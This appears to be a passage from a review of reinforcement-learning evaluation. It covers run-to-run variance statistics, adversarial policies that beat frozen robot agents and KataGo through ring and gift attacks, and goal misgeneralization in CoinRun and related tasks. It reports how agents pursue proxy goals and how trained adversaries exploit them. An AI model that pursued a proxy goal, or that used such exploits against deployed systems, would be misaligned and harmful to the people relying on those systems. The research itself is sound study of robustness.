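The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, here 1.0. Runs above the target count as zero shortfall, so an enormous score on one game cannot make up for failure on another. DeepMind Control scores cannot exceed 1 after division by 1,000, so their optimality gap is 1 minus the mean. The argument against the mean is also weaker on these tasks, because no single task can produce an enormous score.

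The last row of the table is one point on a performance profile, a curve that shows what share of runs score above each possible threshold $\tau$. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, its height is

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the bracket counts 1 if that score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The profile of the eight runs drops to 75% just after 0.2 and stays there until 0.8, so the two failures are easy to see.

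Patterson and colleagues object to using the interquartile mean to get by with fewer runs. They saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN on nearly every task they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space, and in Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff in every episode. They argue that trimming these agents ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. On a benchmark with six tasks and ten runs each, trimming removes the fifteen lowest scores, which could include every run on the hardest task.

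Agarwal and colleagues chose the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms over many tasks, where it detects a given improvement with far fewer runs than the median. They also recommend reporting it with an interval and a performance profile. For the eight runs above, the bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean reaches below 0.4, because about a third of resamples contain at least three failures and the trimming removes only two. Readers who see the interval therefore get some warning of the failures that they would not get from the figure of 0.85 alone.

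### Differences between runs and between episodes

A confidence interval shows how well researchers know an average, not how much individual agents differ. With 1,000 runs, they could know an algorithm's mean score very precisely even if a third of its agents had failed. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much agents differ by training two popular algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, most of them from the DeepMind suite. They scored each run by its average return over all of training.

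On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near 0. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded them. If, for example, 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the range starts at 193. The standard deviation works best when scores form a bell curve, but only about 32% of the sets of 100 runs were compatible with one. Many others were lopsided or had two peaks.

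Tanaka and Mahmood therefore prefer the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which covers the middle 90% of runs. They used it to compare PPO and SAC with the model-learning algorithm TD-MPC2 and its predecessor, TD-MPC. They included only the 21 DeepMind tasks where each algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored at least 200 points, because runs that all fail have similar scores, which makes an algorithm look consistent. TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks. The average distance was 293 points for PPO, 199 for SAC, 182 for TD-MPC2 and 120 for TD-MPC. The order stayed the same when they counted only the last 100,000 steps of training, so it was not just a result of some runs learning later than others.

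Two algorithms can be easy to compare even when each one's results differ widely between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and its successor Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games. Both algorithms varied a lot from run to run, but Rainbow's near-worst runs generally outperformed DQN's near-best ones, so a handful of runs would probably have been enough to rank them on those games.

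The gap was much smaller in *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models. It ran training three times with each of two rewards and measured how strongly the models' behavior depended on their reasoning. The first reward gave effects of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the second gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The second has the higher average, but a researcher who had trained only once with each reward could have concluded that the first had the larger effect.

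Tanaka and Mahmood combined all the episodes of a run into one number, so their results do not show how much a single trained agent varies between episodes. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) examined variation both between trained models and between episodes on a physical robot arm, although its policies learned from human demonstrations rather than from reward. One model trained with a method called Diffusion Policy reached a ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while another trained with the same method reached it in 2 of 20. Both usually missed at the first attempt, but one was much better at recovering. Diffusion Policy was also the least consistent method when the researchers tested the same model again. They detected no difference between models trained with another method, $\pi_{0.5}$. The number of runs and episodes a comparison needs may therefore differ between methods.

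### Whether a rigorous ranking is affordable

Patterson and colleagues think better experimental design is the answer to unreliable comparisons. They believe five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and even 30 can be too few if rare failures skew the scores. They also want researchers to choose a statistic that fits the question. A confidence interval suits questions about average performance, while questions about how individual agents will behave call for a tolerance interval, which estimates the range containing, say, 90% of the agents an algorithm produces. A tolerance interval is slightly wider when there are few runs, but unlike a confidence interval, it does not shrink toward zero width as runs accumulate.

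Many researchers do not meet even the minimum standard. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. Of these, 38 did not discuss multiple training runs, and only 22 reported several runs and analyzed how they varied.

The obvious objection to Patterson and colleagues' advice is that it requires too much computing. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so 30 runs would take more than 6,000. Patterson and colleagues partly answer this objection by distinguishing scientific studies from demonstrations. A team whose system takes a lot of computing to train can demonstrate what is possible without making a general claim about the algorithm. One run may be enough for that, as long as nobody presents it as proof that the algorithm is better than another.

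Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that ranking algorithms rigorously often takes more computation than researchers have. They ran eight standard algorithms on fourteen small, classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, to closely approximate the true scores. They then drew smaller samples and checked how often bootstrap intervals missed those scores. They concluded that researchers should not trust these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per task. Even with 100 runs, the intervals averaged about 0.15 wide, on a scale where scores generally fall between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm was ahead on every task.

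Jordan and colleagues' estimate of 1,000 runs comes from a harder test than the one behind Agarwal and colleagues' finding that about ten runs can be enough. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, whereas Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals of one algorithm. Jordan and colleagues also used the mean, because they wanted a measure that includes the worst runs. Their estimate applies to picking a winner from several close competitors. A comparison such as Rainbow against DQN on Tanaka and Mahmood's five games would need far fewer runs.

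Faster simulators also make more runs practical. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, was fast enough to allow 20 runs on each of eight tasks. On average, the confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% with ten runs, too wide to distinguish algorithms that differ by 10%. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power will solve the problem, since researchers tend to move on to more demanding benchmarks.

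Jordan and colleagues propose that researchers rely less on rankings and do more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the 144 papers they surveyed from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance and only 35% included such experiments. In one example, they tested several ways of making an agent explore a small maze of four rooms. Some added a bonus for unfamiliar actions, while others started episodes in places the agent had rarely visited. Besides the agent's return, they measured how close it came to the best possible behavior from every position in the maze. Starting from rarely visited places improved behavior across much more of the maze, which a table of returns from the usual starting point would not have shown.

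Such experiments still need repeated runs. Jordan and colleagues trained each agent 100 times, which was practical because their maze was so small, but a result from a small maze may not hold in a larger environment. For systems that researchers can train only once, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing the training, briefly trying a change, measuring its effect and then restoring the original state. This tests the change at one stage of one run, but it doesn't measure how often a full training run would succeed.

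Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, goes further and argues that the field should stop focusing solely on performance. Castro, who also co-wrote the 2021 re-analysis, agrees with Voelcker and colleagues that good Atari scores are not an end in themselves. The aim is to develop methods that work on new problems, and a ranking may be a poor guide to which methods will. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another. More training runs on the same games would not fix this. Scores also depend on details such as whether losing a life ends the episode, and popular software packages differ in their defaults. Castro recommends looking at results game by game and asking why an algorithm does well on some and badly on others.

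An engineer choosing an algorithm still needs to know which one performs better, and Castro does not want to abandon benchmarks or accept worse performance. The more serious difficulty with game-by-game analysis is that explaining why an algorithm does well on one game takes more training runs than ranking algorithms overall, unless the difference on that game is large. An overall score for 26 games with five runs each uses 130 results, but a claim about one game uses only five. With so many games to check, a researcher will also find some where the new algorithm seems better by chance.

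## Robot wrestling and football against a trained adversary

Training an algorithm more times gives a more certain estimate of its average score, but only on the same test. In a game between two agents, the opponent is the test, and an agent can look strong because its usual opponents never try what would beat it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such weaknesses by training each new opponent against a single agent.

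They used four games that Bansal and colleagues had built in the MuJoCo simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot tries to run across a finish line and another tries to block it. Kick and Defend is a football penalty with a kicker and a goalkeeper. Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants are wrestling matches in a round arena, the first between humanoids and the second between four-legged robots. The last robot standing wins. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

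Bansal and colleagues trained their agents by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze these agents, which they called victims, so that they could no longer learn. They then trained an adversary against each victim for 20 million time steps, under 3% of the victim's training. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. At the end of each episode, the adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw.

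### One learner instead of two

When two agents learn at once, each faces a moving target, because a tactic that works now may fail after the other's next update. Freezing the victim removes this difficulty. Suppose that in state $s$ the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$. The next state depends on both actions through the game's transition rule $T$. But a frozen victim always draws its action from the same policy $\pi_\nu$, so the victim can be folded into the rule:

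$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad \text{where } a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The new rule $T_\alpha$ stays the same throughout training. The adversary therefore has an ordinary one-player problem, like learning to control the Hopper, except that the simulator contains another robot. Any standard algorithm can work on it, and Gleave and colleagues used PPO. The attacker only needs to play against the victim, not see inside its network. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker in the same way, notes that a small network is enough for the attacker because the problem is much simpler.

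The most that any opponent could gain from a fixed policy is called its exploitability. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, the definition is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} J_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*.$$

Here $J_\alpha$ is the adversary's expected return, and $v^*$ is the return its side would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v^*$ is 0. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0, while one who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, even if they have won every game against people who always choose scissors.

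In larger games nobody can check every possible opponent, so researchers train one and measure how well it does. The result is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, since a better attack might gain more, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. In *Beyond Reasoning*, attackers earned less and less against later versions of the poker agent, down to about 0.25 units per round. The later versions may have had fewer weaknesses, or the attackers may have been too weak to find the ones that remained.

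### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker beats the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary beats the same runner in 86%. The adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without the two touching. If the runner and the normal blocker had been in equilibrium, with neither able to gain by changing its policy, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games against this runner, so self-play had stopped well short of the robust policy it was supposed to produce.

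The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground, and it beats the median kicker more often than the best normal goalkeeper does.

Wrestling gave mixed results, because a sumo robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in a stable position in the center of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than the normal opponents did. If a robot fell before its opponent touched it, Bansal and colleagues had counted the match as a draw, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss. The victims had trained under the more lenient rule, which may account for some of the adversary's wins.

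The attack mostly failed in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they thought a victim would be easier to confuse when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes, and an ant's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over than a two-legged one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of observations.

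Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost merely because the adversary was unlike any opponent they had met in training. They pitted the victims against a robot that moved at random and one that did not move at all. These robots won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in both forms of sumo, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to beat the victims there. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, so some of the adversary's success in that game can be explained without a clever attack.

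The 86% comes from the best of five adversaries, against the only runner that Bansal and colleagues had released for that game. Choosing the best of several runs is legitimate here, though it would be a serious fault in a comparison of algorithms, because exploitability is defined as a maximum and one successful adversary is enough to establish a lower bound. With 1,000 games per pairing, luck could have had little effect on the result. We can't tell from this result how often self-play produces a runner with this weakness.

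### The masking test

The adversary might have been winning by getting in the way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner, identical to the original except that its observation of the opponent's position was fixed at a typical starting value. They ran it against the same two blockers without retraining any of the agents.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
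|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner, which could not see its opponent, did much worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of the time against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been beating the unmasked runner through what that runner observed. The test also shows that the runner was physically able to cross the line with a robot lying on the ground nearby, so it did not lose for lack of running skill.

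The four results form a cycle. The normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary, which beats the normal runner, which beats the normal blocker slightly more often than not. Rating systems such as Elo, used in chess, give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. No set of ratings can fit this table, because the normal runner would need a higher rating than the masked runner to fit the top row and a lower one to fit the bottom row. A player's rating in this game would depend mostly on which opponents were included.

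The adversary's score is also misleading. It looks like by far the better blocker from its record against the normal runner, but it hardly ever stops a runner that ignores it.

Recent work on card games has found the same problem with rankings. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several training recipes in a playoff among the resulting agents and against four outside opponents: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. The same recipe did best against all four outside opponents but finished near the bottom of the playoff. It had played more of its training games against fixed opponents, which seems to have made it better against unfamiliar styles but worse against its peers. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the study trained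 only one such opponent per defense.

Win rates in self-play don't reveal these failures, because both sides change together. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports an agent that won 73.5% of games against a random player after 8,000 episodes but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout the collapse.

### What retraining fixed

The natural remedy is to retrain the victim against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell from nearly nine in ten to about one in ten, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against the adversary in some episodes and the normal blocker in others, kept more of that skill. But the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, about ten percentage points more than before retraining.

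Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they now did so by lying flat and tripping the runner, which is a way of blocking. The researchers took this as a sign that retraining does protect against confusion, and hoped that many rounds of retraining against a varied pool of opponents would work better.

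Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, strengthened the attack in the same four games by training a second network to imitate the victim, so that the adversary could anticipate its moves. The new adversaries won or drew significantly more often than earlier ones. Victims retrained against them also resisted adversaries produced by other attack algorithms, though a new adversary trained against the retrained victims is a harder test.

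### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not very good at their games by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

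Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This worked because, under the scoring rules for computer Go, a few stray enemy stones can cancel a player's points for a whole territory. Since a Go player might well dismiss this as a technicality, they modified KataGo so that it could not pass early and trained another adversary.

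The second adversary won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

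This adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but the amateurs easily beat the adversary, which gives another cycle. Wang and colleagues treat such a cycle as the mark of a real exploit, because without one the adversary could simply be a stronger Go player than KataGo.

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later experiments. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo sees too few to learn how they work, and what it learns from the many ordinary races to capture doesn't carry over well enough. There are also many kinds of ring, and an adversary settles on whichever flaw it finds first.

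### Defenses and the attacks that followed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small fraction of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo uses.

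| Defense | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
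| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defenses worked well against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. The version trained on ring positions never lost to the original adversary, and after nine rounds the retrained version beat all the earlier adversaries in its series. Tests against only those opponents would have suggested that the problem was solved. The gift attack, which did not use a ring, set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids that capture. According to KataGo's developer, that rule almost never matters, and the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes.

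The defenses did make KataGo harder to attack. The 4% in the table is far below the original KataGo's 97% at the same number of visits, although the last adversary of the series did better at a much higher number of visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but producing the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as the retraining.

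Much of the newer research tries to improve the attacker, because a defense can only be as good as the attacks it trains on. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, argues that an attacker rewarded only for the victim's losses can stop improving, so the victim overfits to a weak opponent. Its method instead rewards the attacker directly for causing safety failures. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that language models trained alongside an attacker that kept learning became more robust than models trained against frozen attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations that a fixed agent handles badly, without training an opponent.

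In cooperative games, an adversary rewarded for a low team score can get one by sabotaging its own play, which reveals nothing about its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a training method that prevents such sabotage and still finds weaknesses in existing agents.

Another approach replaces plain self-play with a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such methods with an agent trained in a single-player setting. One was league training, which AlphaStar also used, and the other was PSRO, which repeatedly adds a new best response to a growing pool. Both produced policies that were harder to exploit. But an attacker trained with PPO eventually won more than half its games against every policy tested, so none was close to an equilibrium.

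### Ordinary strength and the worst case

One objection is that these results reveal little about ordinary competence. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. If every practical policy loses to some opponent, finding such an opponent is not very surprising.

KataGo's ordinary strength is also hard to dispute. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026), but he needed a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, he also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

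The objection is right about claims limited to opponents who play normal Go. It is weaker when opponents can study the program. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The co-author even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The bot used an earlier version of KataGo than the one Shin played, but no version of a superhuman program should lose with a nine-stone head start.

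Tseng and colleagues ask whether a person would make the same losing blunder, how much computing power an attacker needs, and whether extra thinking time lets the program recover. These questions are a better test than whether a weakness exists at all. KataGo does badly on the first, because novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. It has improved on the other two with each defense, but it is still vulnerable.

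The same distinction applies to the robots. It is fair to say that the runner usually gets past blockers trained by self-play, and its losses to the adversary don't change that. They do refute the broader claim that the runner can get past a blocker, since it fails against a robot lying on the floor. Gleave and colleagues add that engineers normally test a safety-critical system and then freeze it before use, which leaves it vulnerable to anyone who can practice against a copy.

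The latest KataGo network attacked in published work is from May 2024, and volunteers have trained stronger ones since. KataGo's training site rates the networks on about two million games, all between KataGo networks, which may inflate the ratings slightly, according to the site. Those games can show that a new network beats the old ones, but somebody would have to train a new adversary against it to find out whether it still loses to the ring attack.

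## CoinRun and skill that serves the wrong goal

When a runner falls over in front of an adversary, it also loses the game, so the result doesn't show which goal it was pursuing. Skill and goal are much easier to separate in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" require the same behavior and earn the same reward. Moving the coin makes the two goals require different behavior without changing the obstacles. An agent that still runs and jumps well but passes the coin is an example of goal misgeneralization, not reward hacking, because only the coin earns a reward.

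### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the original experiment. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin was placed randomly within reach. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles from the variety of levels, but they could not learn that the coin mattered because its position never varied.

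The researchers measured failures of skill and failures of goal on different levels. On training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, they counted a failure of skill when the agent died or got stuck and so reached neither the coin nor the end. On levels with a moved coin, they counted a failure of goal when the agent missed the coin but reached the end. An agent that dies on a moved-coin level therefore doesn't count as having the wrong goal. But the skill figure comes from levels where running right is correct, so it doesn't show whether the agent could turn back for a coin it had passed.

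The researchers also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents pursued the wrong goal, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm, ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. Their agents also headed for the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. The researchers also trained agents with the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along every level, rather than anywhere in a few levels. These agents went on to collect coins anywhere.

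### What an agent that ignores the coin would score

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a comparison, this rate doesn't show that the agent usually goes for the coin, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, where an agent may run into it by accident.

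To estimate how often this happens, Armstrong and colleagues built a baseline agent that switches at random between three moves: right, right while jumping, and right and down. The baseline got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did better by 3.63 percentage points, which is probably too large a gap to be luck over so many levels, but is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. It had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends, so it would survive longer and bump into more coins even if it ignored them. They also watched the trained agent play, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

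This baseline is flawed because it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in goal. DeepMind's replication avoided the problem by testing the same trained agent with the coin made invisible, much as Gleave and colleagues had masked the runner's view of its opponent. The average reward was nearly identical, so seeing the coin made almost no difference. The original researchers similarly calculated how often an agent that treated the coin as invisible would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

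Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, a method developed by Aligned AI, the company where some of them work. The ACE agent collected images from 50 of the new levels, without any reward, and produced two guesses about what the reward was for. A person could pick the right guess by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 more training steps on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16.20 points above the baseline. It also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the success rate alone doesn't show whether it died there or went elsewhere. Other researchers would also find the result hard to repeat because the algorithm is proprietary.

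### Lost skill or a wrong goal

The ACE result helps show whether the standard agent could have collected moved coins at all. DeepMind's definition of goal misgeneralization requires this ability. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally counts a system as capable of a task if it needs only a little extra training to become good at it, compared with learning from scratch. The 100,000 extra steps are 0.05% of the 200 million in standard training, so agents with standard training probably had most of the skill they needed to collect moved coins.

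In another of DeepMind's cases, one agent failed in both ways. It had to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D landscape. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck near one spot. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent's observations included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

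Nobody set out to produce this failure, so it is better evidence than CoinRun of what happens in practice. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to go wrong. Such examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

### Which goal the agent learned instead

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to head for the tall wall that was always next to the coin in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

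PPO trains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. In a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. A researcher who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

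In the same study, an agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape, and the agent could not have learned that from its training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given color and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with a new target. Afterwards, each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modeled the agent's choices as

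$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' behavior outside training was therefore fairly consistent, although the training reward did not contribute to that consistency.

Shape usually influenced these agents more than color, whereas color mattered more in the choice between the gem and the line, so a single test doesn't reliably show which feature an agent will follow. After training on a second target, agents also kept some preference for features of the first. A designer who retrains an agent to correct a wrong goal should therefore test for the old goal as well as the new one.

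### How much variety is enough

The 2% of random coins that worked so well in CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small share of varied levels can fail. They call a level "distinguishing" if the best behavior for the proxy goal can be a poor choice for the true one, as in a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level. On average, it therefore falls short of the best policy by no more than $\alpha$:

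$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \le \alpha.$$

Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it may stop at a policy with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the agent collects keys and earns reward for opening chests, and most training levels have more chests than keys. An agent that has learned to value the keys themselves keeps collecting them even when there are few chests to open. Ordinary training avoided the wrong goal in the dish task when about 1% of levels were distinguishing, but the other two tasks needed about 10%.

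Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method keeps selecting those levels. In the corner task, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which was given the exact best return for each level, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%. When the method had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. The method also needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

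### Predicting behavior from a goal

In CoinRun, researchers could watch the agent and guess which wrong goal it was pursuing. A formal measure would be useful where the behavior is harder to read. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule with no goal. In a 20-by-20 grid, this test classed paths to the wrong square as goal-directed and the wandering of a lost agent as not goal-directed. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

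MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a related measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a goal described by a utility function $U$, which gives a value to each outcome,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

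Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model of an agent that pursues $U$. At $\beta = 0$ the modeled agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more reliably. The formula uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent's behavior, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of its predictions is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

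Applying the same formula to a mouse that always goes right reproduces the CoinRun problem:

| Mouse | Position of the cheese | MEG for reaching the cheese | MEG for reaching the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Left or right at random | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | Left or right at random | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | Left or right at random | 0 | 0.69 |
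| Always goes right | Always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the cheese is always on the right, the two goals predict the mouse's behavior equally well. The formula distinguishes them only when the cheese moves, so it cannot replace a test that moves the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the situations tested among its limits.

A low MEG can also mean that researchers tested for the wrong goal. One version of MEG searches over many possible goals, but someone still has to choose which features of the world those goals may depend on. If the features include the agent's own actions, any agent with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score, because doing exactly what it does counts as a possible goal.

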